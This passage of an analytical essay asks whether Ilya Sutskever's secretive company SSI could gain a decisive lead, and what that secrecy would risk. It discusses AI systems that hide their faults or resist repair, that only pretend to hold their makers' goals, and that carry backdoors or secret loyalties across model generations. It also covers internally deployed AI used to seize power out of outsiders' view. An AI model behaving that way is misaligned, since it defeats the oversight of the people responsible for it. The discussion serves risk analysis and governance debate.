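Sutskever's argument about imitation also has a gap, because it fits a company that sells its models better than it fits SSI. Rivals learn from a release that something new is possible, and SSI may not release anything for a long time. If it used a working system only inside the company (internal deployment), its competitors might have no reason to change direction until somebody talked. The secret might not last, since employees change jobs and investors give interviews.

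Among companies that sell their models, leads were very short in late 2026. On 12 November, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an issue of a weekly newsletter, listed the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 among the week's three big stories. A week later, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, and was three points behind it on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

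OpenAI can't have copied Fable in a week, so the two companies must have reached the same level in parallel. That is good evidence that nobody had a large lead in public models. It is weaker evidence about how quickly a company could copy a method it had never seen, and we can't tell from public models what each company keeps for itself.

The larger laboratories are also automating their own research. Mowshowitz's list of three stories also included a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, on the acceleration of AI research and development. A week later Mowshowitz wrote that, on current trends, superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, adding, "We also might not." This is one commentator's uncertain forecast. Still, the standard methods show little sign of petering out, a year after Sutskever predicted they would.

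This makes it less likely that SSI will gain a decisive lead. Its rivals are still advancing, which makes them harder to overtake. And if automated research leads to an intelligence explosion, one of them may well get there first, with more chips than SSI has.

### Suppliers and governments

SSI depends on other companies for its computing power. Before the Nvidia deal it relied mainly on chips designed by Google, one of its largest competitors, according to 卜, in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*. Nvidia doesn't compete with SSI in the same way, but it also backs SSI's rivals and has no obvious interest in seeing one customer win. It has invested in Thinking Machines Lab, another young AI company led by a former OpenAI executive, and agreed to deploy Vera Rubin systems there that draw at least one gigawatt of electricity. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent with OpenAI for at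 least ten gigawatts, with an investment of up to $100 billion, as NVIDIA (2025) announced. The letter only states a plan, and SSI has never published its own figure in gigawatts.

A supplier could in principle slow SSI down by delaying chips or selling more to its rivals. That wouldn't stop a software loop running on machines SSI already had, which is another reason why it matters so much whether such a loop is possible. Sutskever linked the most extreme power to size, imagining AI running on a "continent-sized" cluster of computers. Nobody could build a cluster that large without help from suppliers or without governments knowing.

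Governments are the larger obstacle to a company acting alone. Forethought compares three kinds of project that might build AGI first: a private company, a single government and a group of governments. It considers the company least likely to end up ruling the world. The company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor what the company does, and can take it over, or threaten to, once the danger is clear. Other countries would find it much harder to restrain a government's project, although they might threaten war or cut off its supply of chip-making components.

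The argument is strong as long as the government notices in time, since an army can't stop a company that has already learned to disable it. If a company has public products, officials can learn a good deal about its capabilities by using them. To learn about SSI's, they would need inspectors, informants or the company's cooperation, and it is unknown whether the American government has any of these. Forethought expects a government to step in if a private project succeeds first, but warns that the resulting government project would be put together hastily.

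### What would have to be true

For SSI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, five things would have to hold:

- Its method works, and goes on working with much more compute.
- Rivals neither discover the method nor learn of it until too late.
- The method sets off rapid progress that lasts long enough, on chips SSI can get.
- No government or supplier stops the company in time.
- The company can turn its technical lead into control over states.

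The answer depends heavily on confidence in every step, as some invented numbers illustrate. If each of the five conditions has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance of all five is about 3%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. If the third condition gets 50%, in line with the published estimate for a software loop, and the other four get 80% each, the result is about 20%. Even that is a generous estimate for SSI, because nobody outside the company has shown that its method works, and the closest thing to evidence is Nvidia's decision to invest.

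None of the writers discussed here estimates the chance that a small private company gains such a lead. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is "fairly likely" and can't rule out one that is very fast, long and concentrated in a single project, but it ranks private companies last among the projects that might come to rule. Sutskever expects several superintelligences at about the same time. On either view, SSI is unlikely to gain a decisive lead, but the chance is not negligible given the stakes.

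A lead of a few months is easier to imagine. SSI could find something important, keep it quiet, and be ahead of everyone until others found out. That could let a few dozen people choose what the first superintelligence is like and when everybody else hears about it, though it wouldn't let SSI dominate the world's governments.

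## What does secrecy add to the danger?

Secrecy makes a powerful AI project more dangerous because outsiders can't catch mistakes in a system they don't know exists, and they can't resist a concentration of power until they notice it. But secrecy also keeps dangerous methods away from people who would use them carelessly, and it may slow a race to build superintelligence.

How much secrecy adds to the danger depends on what superintelligence turns out to be like. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance doctrine" holds that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The "extinction doctrine" holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over many human tasks without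 giving anyone the means to defeat all rivals. If the replacement doctrine is right, SSI's secrecy is close to ordinary trade secrecy. If the dominance doctrine is right, the main danger of secrecy is that someone could gain power without outsiders noticing. If the extinction doctrine is right, nobody will control the system, so its ownership hardly matters and the main danger is that outsiders won't see the developers' mistakes.

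### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, raised both worries together in the group's April 2025 *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He wrote about AGI projects in general and didn't mention SSI.

Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months already passed between a laboratory having a new capability and the public hearing about it. GPT-4 fits that range, since OpenAI had it for six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He expected the delay to grow because leaders would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and rivals racing harder, and because fewer people would need to know about the research once AI did most of it.

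During the delay, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo gave examples of the questions they might face. Should the system always obey, or should it report its makers if they become corrupt? Is it only pretending to have the goals they gave it? Would they accept a slow and expensive redesign that let them read its thoughts? Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated until they were satisfied that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

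A large laboratory has to hide a project from most of its staff if only a few dozen people are to know about it, whereas SSI has only about fifty staff.

Kokotajlo argues that secrecy adds danger because small groups miss errors. Developers notice and fix some faults in an AI system, but other faults lead the system to hide them or resist repair. If developers have given such a system wide access and responsibility, a single fault of this sort could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects at least a few of them in any hurried, largely automated project. He thinks the most likely result of secret development is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is safe. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

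There is good reason to think that outsiders would improve a secret project's judgements about safety. Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that it is easier to deceive yourself about whether your AI is safe than about what it can do, because a capability either works or fails in front of you. A group's optimism can therefore distort its view of safety more than its view of capability. More reviewers wouldn't necessarily help, though, since a system that can fool its makers might also fool ten thousand academics.

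But if the few dozen people build a system that does what they want, Kokotajlo argues that they would hold unprecedented power. They could tell the system to help them take over the American government, and later the world. They would also face smaller temptations, such as asking it how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way.

### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness was bad for humanity. He expected announcements of progress to set off an intense race, which a company that cut corners might win. He thought the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so secrecy does little to slow them. He also thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power, and that the world could avoid concentrating it. He says he isn't confident about any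 of this.

Kokotajlo's historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. It worked hard to stay hidden from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, and succeeded. But Soviet intelligence found out, and he notes that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did. He expects that China will likewise find out about an AGI project while the American public remains unaware of it.

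The example supports Kokotajlo on who gets shut out, but less well on whether secrecy slows rivals down. Even with its spies, the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until 1949, because it still had to build the factories. A thief who copied a finished AI system could skip much of that work. Kokotajlo accepts this point about theft and would keep the model weights from terrorists, but he wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and scientists to study them and criticise the case for their safety.

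He also allows one exception that could apply to SSI. A company couldn't train AGI in secret if the training required something hard to hide, such as learning from millions of conversations with customers. If SSI's system has to learn specific jobs after its release, as Sutskever has suggested, the last stage of the work would have to happen in public. But SSI might already have an extraordinarily capable system by then, and it could use that system for its own research before releasing it.

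### Why outsiders would get no warning

Stix and colleagues briefly discuss SSI, and infer from its founding statement that it will very probably keep every system it builds before superintelligence inside the company, including any that people might regard as AGI. Sutskever has since become less sure of the straight shot, but SSI's behaviour still matches their prediction.

Outsiders normally follow AI progress by using the products and by watching companies build data centres. An intelligence explosion inside a company could escape both. There would be no product, and if the gains came from better software, there might be no new buildings either. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a short calculation. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. Suppose a company uses an AI system internally and raises that to ninefold. The time *t*,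 in years, that it then needs for what used to be a year's progress is given by:

9^t = 3, so t = ½

What used to be a year's progress now takes six months, so the rate of progress has doubled, not tripled as the report says. If it had tripled, the same progress would take four months and the yearly gain would be 27-fold. Even at double the old rate, anyone who relied on the old trend would, after twelve months, be behind by what used to be a year's progress, without having seen anything unusual.

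Outsiders don't have even an old trend to rely on for SSI. They can't tell from its planned tenfold increase in compute what the company does with that compute.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) makes a similar point about regulators. A released system attracts user complaints, independent research, press coverage and the attention of competitors. With an internal system, outsiders learn only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper found that American and European rules leave gaps in covering internal systems, and that regulators can get stuck because they need information to know where to look, but have to look to get it. Regulators know that SSI exists and what it wants to build, but they have no sign of when to pay attention.

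Stix and colleagues fear that a company working in secret could acquire abilities that until now only states have had, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons. In a democracy, elections, courts and a constitution restrain the state's use of such abilities, but the usual restraints on companies might not work well. Regulators may be too slow, and a workforce of AI systems won't go on strike. SSI has few employees who could strike, and it has no customers who could take their business elsewhere.

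A company could gain political power without planning to. Governments might come to depend on its AI for military or strategic work, and ministers might start to treat the AI's advice as infallible. Somebody in government would know about the company's role, whereas a deliberate seizure of power would be harder to detect.

All of this reasoning is about systems that, as far as outsiders can tell, don't exist yet, and the report acknowledges that it draws on little knowledge of what companies do internally. It identifies a way for a company to gain power unseen, but it doesn't show that any company is trying to.

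### Could fifty people seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed work on deliberate seizures of power. It describes three ways AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over a state. The analysis covers heads of state and military officials as well as company leaders, so applying it to a firm of about fifty people is an inference.

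Would-be dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and many coups have failed because enough soldiers and civil servants refused. AI that could do these jobs would remove that check if it obeyed whoever was in charge. Such AI would be most useful to someone who already commands an army or a ministry, and SSI commands neither. It could matter more inside the company. If AI did the research, SSI's leaders could carry on after their colleagues resigned in protest.

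A small staff also means fewer people who might raise the alarm. Suppose that everyone who knows about an abuse has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one of them speaks is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each person independently has a 2% chance of exposing an abuse, exposure is almost certain with 500 people, about 64% likely with 50, and about 18% likely with 10. The unilateralist's curse follows the same arithmetic, except that here the public benefits from having many people who can act alone. The 2% is invented, and the real figure could vary with the size of the firm. People in a small company often know more about each other's work, which makes an abuse harder to hide, but they may also be closer friends and own larger shares, which could make them less willing to expose it.

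Secret loyalties are the second mechanism. An AI system with a hidden disposition to serve one person could pass it on to the successors it helped to train. Fifty people offer fewer independent checks on the training than a large laboratory does, and one of them might turn the system against the others. Stix and colleagues mention the danger that a rogue employee could plant a backdoor that persists across generations of models.

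But how much harm a hidden loyalty can do depends on where people use the AI. It could be devastating in a system that runs drones or drafts a government's legal advice. As far as anyone knows, SSI doesn't supply armies or governments, so the danger would mostly begin when it released an AI. Outsiders would have had no earlier versions to study by then.

SSI best fits the third mechanism, exclusive access, in which a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at things like hacking, strategy and weapons design. SSI sells nothing, so any system it has is already exclusive. Hacking could give fifty people some control over an army without the support of a single officer, particularly if the army has automated its weapons. But the mechanism works only if SSI gets well ahead of its rivals and of the governments' own defences, which is unlikely.

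A firm of this size would therefore be better at hiding a plot than at carrying one out. It would become more dangerous with a partner who already had soldiers and officials. Kokotajlo's essay suggests how it might find one. He argues that even a project whose leaders meant harm would want to tell the President. Otherwise a whistleblower might alarm the White House into shutting the project down, whereas a President who was already involved would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. No public evidence suggests that SSI has or wants such an arrangement.

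### The case for secrecy

Bostrom's paper favours some kinds of openness, but it also gives the most serious reason for keeping AI research closed, which is that secrecy can preserve a lead that gives a developer time for safety work. Suppose a laboratory has a working superintelligence but needs another six months to make it controllable. If it is a year ahead, it can stop and do the work, but if it is only a month ahead, stopping may just let somebody less careful overtake it. A developer also needs a large lead to accept safety measures that make its AI perform worse, for example by running a hundred times slower.

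Publishing methods shortens leads and lets more groups into the race, which worsens the unilateralist's curse and makes it harder for everyone to agree to wait. Bostrom accepted that openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and he found that attractive. But he worried more about a world of many competing powers, any of which might release something like a deadly engineered microbe. If the main aim is to prevent human extinction, he thought, the political effects of a closer race are probably negative overall.

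This argument for secrecy has force, but only if the laboratory is well ahead and would use its lead to be careful. If SSI were only level with the leading laboratories, secrecy wouldn't give it an extra six months. The fear of concentrated power depends on the same lead, because a company with six months to spare could finish its safety work or, if it were ambitious, use the time to make its position permanent.

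Closed research also affects small companies unevenly. If every laboratory had to discover everything for itself, large ones would nearly always win. Bostrom noted that when research is shared, a small group can win by adding one last insight to what everyone already knows, so openness could make it more likely that a few people capture the future. SSI may be in this position, since it can read what others have published, including the transformer paper, and publishes nothing in return.

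In the replies to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on the forum LessWrong, some readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected competition between American companies. China may learn everything through spies, but one reader doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If a company published its internal test results and let outsiders use its models, rivals would learn which line of research works, find it easier to raise money, and be able to train their own models on the outputs. This applies especially to SSI, whose main asset seems to be an idea.

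Another reader answered that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is going on anyway, while everyone else lacks credible evidence and can dismiss the rumours as hype. SSI's record partly supports this. Nvidia saw the research, and an investor announced a launch that never happened.

Another objection was that information should pass from reckless companies to careful ones, not the reverse. If the careful companies also guard their secrets best, a general duty to disclose would disadvantage them most. SSI would presumably call itself careful, but outsiders can't check because it keeps the evidence secret.

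In the most radical reply, a reader denied that disclosure spreads power at all. The reader argued that if developers tell the President, the power moves to the President, and if they try to set up a democratic process, the government will take it over or the process will work badly. Another reader hoped that the winning project, such as "Ilya's lab", would shut the White House out at the end. This reader could imagine Sutskever making last-minute changes so that the AGI worked for humanity, whatever the government had ordered. Sutskever might do that, but everyone else would then be relying on his good intentions, and he refused to rely on Musk's in 2017.

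### Methods, capabilities, safety evidence and intended use

People who argue about secrecy often have different secrets in mind. A company can hide how its AI works, what the AI can do, why the company believes it is safe, or what it plans to use it for. SSI has disclosed very little about any of these. The arguments for and against secrecy bear on them differently:

| Argument | Methods | Capabilities | Safety evidence | Intended use |
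|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals and thieves could copy the work | Supports secrecy | Supports some secrecy | Supports secrecy only where it reveals methods | No bearing |
| A small group will miss errors | Against secrecy towards safety researchers | Against secrecy | Against secrecy | Little bearing |
| Society would get no warning | Little bearing | Against secrecy | Against secrecy | Against secrecy |
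| Hidden AI could help someone seize power | Little bearing | Against secrecy | Against secrecy, since tests might reveal hidden loyalties | Against secrecy |

Secrecy is easiest to defend for methods, but even that defense depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. Bostrom observed that if it is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today would have spread widely by the final stage of the race anyway. Sutskever's range for superintelligence is 5 to 20 years. If it is closer to 20 years away, SSI's current silence about its methods protects its commercial position more than it protects the world. If it is much closer, SSI has a better reason to hide its methods, and governments need more urgently to know what its systems can do.

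Capabilities are a harder case. A laboratory could help banks and governments prepare by reporting that its AI finds flaws in banking software, without explaining how it built the AI. But rivals would also learn that such an AI is possible. Bostrom called the effect of this kind of openness mixed, and noted that some people would prefer to inform only selected audiences. Stix and colleagues recommend telling cleared staff and the relevant government agencies about capabilities. That would address much of the concern about warning while revealing less to competitors, but it would not reassure anyone who fears the government itself.

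Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good" as long as it didn't reveal too much else. SSI could find that condition hard to meet. Its research is reportedly about how AI generalises, and a method that improves generalisation might make a system both more capable and more predictable. Publishing the evidence of safety could then mean publishing the method. But SSI could still let a few independent experts examine the system in confidence.

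SSI's silence is hardest to justify about how it intends to use its system. Bostrom generally welcomed openness about a project's values, goals and governance, because rivals who expect to share in its success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. SSI could say who may give its system orders, or what it would refuse to do for a government, without helping thieves or competitors. It may have said nothing because it hasn't decided these questions.

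## Who would decide how SSI's finished system is used?

As far as outsiders can tell, Sutskever would decide how SSI's finished system is used. The evidence for this is thin, mainly his job title and one story about a takeover offer. SSI has published no procedure for the decision and has named nobody who could overrule him. The American government could probably step in, but only if it learned about the system in time.

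### Six separate decisions

Control over an AI system involves at least six decisions, and a different person or body could make each of them.

| Decision | What it settles | Public statements by SSI or Sutskever |
|---|---|---|
| When is the system ready? | Whether the evidence of safety is good enough for anyone to rely on it | Safety should stay ahead of capabilities; no test or outside judge named |
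| Who gets access? | Whether staff, customers, one government or everybody can use it | Release would be gradual; no order of access given |
| Whose instructions does it follow? | Who wins when a user, the company and a government want different things | No rule announced |
| What does it refuse? | Which orders it won't carry out, even from its owner | It should not harm humanity on a large scale |
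| What values does it have? | How it acts when no instruction covers the case | Several candidates, which have changed over time |
| Who can change any of this later? | Whether the earlier choices last | No rule announced |

A company can make one of these decisions in the public's favor and the rest in its own. For example, it could sell its system to everybody on equal terms but let its own staff use a version that refuses nothing, which would leave the staff far more powerful than their customers. Access also starts long before any release, when the first researcher gives the system a task.

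The power to make changes later is probably the most important of the six, because whoever has it can undo the others. If SSI promised that its system would never help anyone rig an election, but could quickly and secretly retrain it, the promise would hold only as long as the company chose to keep it.

### Who controls the company

In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Sutskever's power therefore depends on his share of the votes, which may be very different from his share of the company. Many startup founders hold shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 20% of the shares, and each carries ten votes while everyone else's carry one, the founder has 71% of the votes.

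The published funding figures allow a rough estimate of who owns SSI, though not of who controls it. Assume that investors paid $1 billion in 2024 for a fifth of a company worth $5 billion, and $2 billion in 2025 for a sixteenth of one worth $32 billion. The price Nvidia paid in 2026 is unknown. If it added $5 billion to a company still worth $32 billion, it got 5/37 of the total, or 13.5%. Each round shrinks the earlier owners' share, so outside investors would together own:

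1 − (4/5 × 15/16 × 32/37) ≈ 0.35

The founders and employees would own the other 65%, enough to outvote the investors even if every share carried only one vote. Their stake would be larger if Nvidia paid a higher price, and somewhat smaller, but probably still a majority, if SSI raised the extra $4 billion that some outlets' totals imply. Nobody outside SSI knows how the stake is divided among Sutskever, Levy, Gross and the staff.

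Public records add little. Gleanmark's *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a listing of trademark filings, lists SSI as a corporation with an address in Palo Alto. SSI's charter might reveal more, but nobody appears to have published it. If SSI is a Delaware corporation, as most American startups with venture funding are, anyone could order a copy from the state. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* draws on a copy of that competitor's charter obtained from Delaware, which includes the share of votes needed to change the rules of the trust that oversees Anthropic. SSI's charter should show how many votes each class of share carries, but probably not who owns the shares, and founders and investors usually keep their side agreements private.

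The following facts about SSI are not public:

- who sits on its board, and who appoints them
- how many votes Sutskever has
- which decisions its investors can veto
- whether Nvidia got a board seat or any rights to the technology
- whether the charter commits the company to anything besides its shareholders' interests
- who would take control if Sutskever died or left.

The best evidence of who controls SSI is still Sutskever's statement that he "said no" to Meta. In the same conversation, Patel called Gross SSI's previous chief executive, so Gross presumably had that title when the offer came. If so, the chief executive was open to joining Meta, his co-founder refused, and the company stayed independent. That suggests Sutskever had the real authority even before he became chief executive.

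The story has limits as evidence. By "I" he may have meant a board that agreed with him, and perhaps none of the investors wanted to sell either. A shareholder with enough votes to block a sale also can't necessarily order the staff to release a product. Meta made its offer more than a year before Nvidia's large investment, which may have come with new conditions.

### What Sutskever has said about the system's values

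Sutskever first described the values he had in mind to Bloomberg in June 2024. He said that, at the most basic level, a safe superintelligence "will not harm humanity at a large scale", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence*. Beyond that, he wanted it to be a force for good. He said some of the values under consideration were "maybe" those that underpin liberal democracies, "like liberty, democracy, freedom". CTech reported the remarks in much the same terms. The list was tentative, and SSI has never published a final one.

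The basic requirement leaves a lot open. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* asked whether a system would still be safe if it perpetuated racial bias or deceived its users, and noted that Sutskever hadn't said exactly what he wanted a superintelligence to do. Power concentration is an even harder case, because SSI hasn't defined large-scale harm. Most people would probably say the term covers a permanent, peaceful dictatorship, but someone who expected to run it well might disagree.

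Sutskever was no more specific about timing. The Star's *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024) reports that when an interviewer asked in September 2024 whether SSI would release AI as smart as humans before superintelligence, he replied, "Is it safe? Is it a force for good in the world?" In the slightly longer version that the radio station WHBL carried, he added that the world would have changed too much by then for him to offer a definitive plan. His two questions are sensible tests, but they don't settle who judges whether the system has passed.

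By November 2025 he had a different proposal. He told Patel that companies should aspire to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning all beings that can feel. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient. He compared this to human empathy for animals, which he thinks arises because we model others with the same brain circuits we use to model ourselves.

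Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions or quadrillions. He said this might be the wrong criterion if the aim is for people to keep some control over the future. About 8 billion people would make up roughly 0.8% of sentient beings if there were a trillion sentient AIs, and 0.0008% if there were a quadrillion. An AI that gave every sentient being equal weight could put human interests last without any ill will. Whoever owned the data centres could also shift the balance by running more copies of an AI.

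The objection is strong, but caring about a group doesn't have to mean giving each member equal weight. People can care about animals and still give their children priority, and a system could protect certain human rights however many AIs there were. It is also uncertain whether AIs will be sentient. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best, but he thought it had merit and said it would help if companies had a short list of such ideas to draw on.

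He also suggested capping the power of the most powerful superintelligence, which he thought would address many of these concerns. He worried that if a sufficiently powerful system pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly, "we might not like the results". He wasn't sure how to impose a cap, but mentioned "some kind of agreement". A cap would be hard to reconcile with Safe Superintelligence's founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, in which the company promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible. SSI could limit its own system, but without an agreement, someone else might just build a more powerful one.

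He came closest to saying whose instructions an AI should follow when he discussed the distant future. He said one possibility was that every person would have an AI that does their bidding. He would have been happy with that if it could last, but he feared that people would stop taking part. The AI would earn money for its owner, argue for the owner's interests in politics and send back a short report, and the owner would tell it to keep going. His alternative was for people to become partly AI through some advanced brain implant, though he said he didn't like this solution.

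Sutskever also expected companies to converge on a strategy. He thought they would find a way to talk to each other, and that each would want its first real superintelligence to be aligned and to "care for sentient life, care for people, democratic, one of those, some combination thereof". He said SSI was striving for this.

Those aims can conflict. If a majority voted to keep meat cheap by raising chickens in cages, a democratic system would presumably respect the vote. One that cares about all sentient life might try to get around the result, and one that cares only about people might judge the policy by its effect on their health. "Democratic" could itself mean that the system supports elections, that it takes orders from elected governments, or that the public chose its values. A developer whose aim is "one of those" still has to pick one.

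### Good values don't settle who chose them

Sutskever could give a superintelligence excellent values, but he would still have chosen them for everyone else. Similarly, a conqueror can give a country fair courts and a free press, but the citizens didn't choose them, even if they are glad to have them.

Even if everyone accepted his list, someone would have to interpret it. The word "freedom" doesn't settle whether an AI should help a user publish the recipe for a dangerous chemical, or help a government take the recipe down. Developers decide such cases through the examples they train the system on and the answers they reward. A few dozen people could therefore make thousands of small political decisions through work that looks like engineering.

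They would also have to decide whether anyone could revise the values later. Values that SSI can change last only as long as SSI wants them to, but if nobody can change them, everyone who comes later has to live with the first developers' choices, including their mistakes. Sutskever thought that things could go well "at least for quite some time" if the first several very powerful systems cared for humanity or for sentient life. That may be right, but it leaves a lot for the builders of those first systems to decide.

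A defender of SSI could reply that someone has to choose the initial values, and that a democratic system would give most later decisions back. A system that really deferred to elected institutions would limit its makers' power more than any promise could. But its makers would first have to decide which institutions it should defer to, and what it should do when a president and a legislature give it opposite instructions.

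### The standard Sutskever signed in 2023

In May 2023, while he was still at OpenAI, Sutskever published a short post with Altman and Brockman called "Governance of superintelligence". The post called for strong public oversight of the most powerful AI systems and of decisions about deploying them. They thought people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI, and that individual users should have a lot of control within those limits. They admitted that they didn't yet know how to design the democratic process. They also proposed an international authority, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, which could audit the most advanced projects and restrict how they deploy their systems.

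Under that standard, the public would have a large say in what a superintelligence values and refuses, and inspectors would have a say in when it is ready and how widely its makers can release it. SSI has announced nothing that would give outsiders either role.

It would be unfair to say SSI has broken the standard. The post was about systems above some capability threshold, and nobody outside the company knows whether SSI has one. SSI can't submit to the international authority because it doesn't exist, and Sutskever hasn't disowned the post.

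His emphasis has changed, though. In 2023 he wanted the public to set the limits, but in 2025 he talked mostly about what companies should build and how they would come to agree. He treated public involvement more as something that would happen than as something SSI would arrange. Such an agreement could make all the companies safer without giving anyone else a vote.

### Who could overrule the company?

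SSI's investors could overrule Sutskever if they have the votes or the right vetoes. Startup investors commonly negotiate a veto over a sale of the company or the issue of new shares, but seldom over how a product behaves. SSI's investors may have more influence informally, because the company will probably need more money. If SSI is under pressure to deliver a product, as Globes reported, the system could come into public view sooner. But investors act in their own financial interest, and some might want exclusive access to the system rather than a wide release.

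Nvidia also has power as a supplier. Neither company has announced a board seat or a veto for Nvidia, and Nvidia has a reason to stay on good terms with SSI because it expects SSI's insights to help it develop future computing platforms. Its influence should be greatest while SSI is still waiting for machines. After that, a lot depends on whether SSI owns or rents them, which it hasn't said, because a supplier can cut off access to rented machines more easily than it can take back machines it has sold. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes Levy's comment on the deal that deep learning happens when a "small, cracked team operates a big computer", so he evidently expects the team to be in charge of the computer.

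Courts could order SSI to stop doing something, but only after someone had sued. Shareholders could sue if they thought the directors had breached their duties to them, and people harmed by the system could sue for damages. Someone who only feared what SSI might do would find it harder to sue and would have little evidence to show a judge. Musk's case against OpenAI made the founders' emails public, but many of them were by then at least seven years old. If an AI could improve greatly in a few months, disclosure that slow would come far too late.

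### The government's interventions in 2026

The US government has shown that it can act faster. In June 2026, Anthropic released its model Fable 5 and the government restricted it, according to a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The directive covered access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, because of national security concerns about their cyberattack capabilities. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic made it available worldwide again the next day, according to issue #76 of the newsletter.

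At about the same time, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a group of "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could have the model's capabilities assessed. It released the model to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the government. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* also reported that, in tests, Britain's AI Security Institute found ways around the model's safeguards against cyber misuse "within hours". OpenAI said it had dealt with these workarounds before the public release.

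These cases are good evidence that a private company doesn't always make the final decision about who gets access to its AI. Two of the strongest laboratories held back important products when the government wanted them to, even though they were competing intensely with each other. SSI is much smaller and would probably find it at least as hard to refuse.

But both interventions concerned models that the companies were selling or about to sell. Such a company loses customers and revenue if a release is delayed, which gives officials something to bargain with. SSI has no customers or revenue to lose, and if officials told it to delay releasing a system, it could keep using that system for research. Officials would have to control what happens inside the company to affect that research.

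The interventions also dealt with access and timing. They didn't settle what values the models had, whose instructions came first or who could retrain them. They briefly narrowed access, since only OpenAI and its trusted partners could use GPT-5.6 during its two-week restricted preview. This did little harm and may have prevented some. With a superintelligence, two weeks of exclusive access could be very valuable, and whoever chose the partners would have enormous influence.

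### A president in place of a founder

If the government took control of SSI's finished system, the president might make the decisions that Sutskever would otherwise have made. This would have advantages, because voters elect the president and can elect a different one, Congress can remove the president from office, and courts can strike down the president's orders. Voters, Congress and the courts have no comparable power over the head of a private company.

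However, a president with a superintelligence would also command the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. A government that treated the system as a military secret could keep most of Congress from learning what it does, much as the government did with the Manhattan Project. The company could no longer check the government by refusing an improper order. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have no more say over an American president than over SSI.

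Requiring more than one person to agree disperses power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder and a president each have a 5% chance of wanting to abuse the system, and that their intentions are independent. Replacing one with the other leaves the risk at 5%. If either can direct the system alone, the risk rises to 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. If both have to consent, it falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That last figure could be too low, because two people who stood to gain from conspiring might not stay independent for long.

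Sutskever touched on this idea with Patel while discussing whether AI should pursue a single goal. He described government as a "never-ending fight between three parts". A superintelligence that answered only to the president would strengthen one of those parts against the other two.

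## Have company structures restrained the people at the top?

Company structures have a poor record of restraining the people who run leading AI companies, though only one of these structures has been seriously tested. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Five days later he was returning as CEO, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Anthropic has since built a more elaborate check, but no one is publicly known to have used it against the company's leaders. At Meta, the founder has enough votes to replace any director who opposes him.

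A company structure does little to restrain a leader unless someone can dismiss the leader, knows enough to judge when to do it, and can withstand pressure from staff and investors. If they fail, it matters whether anyone outside the company can go to court.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The directors could therefore refuse a profitable plan they thought dangerous. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

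Three directors left during 2023, and by November the board still hadn't replaced them. The six remaining directors were Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The three outsiders needed one more vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever gave it to them.

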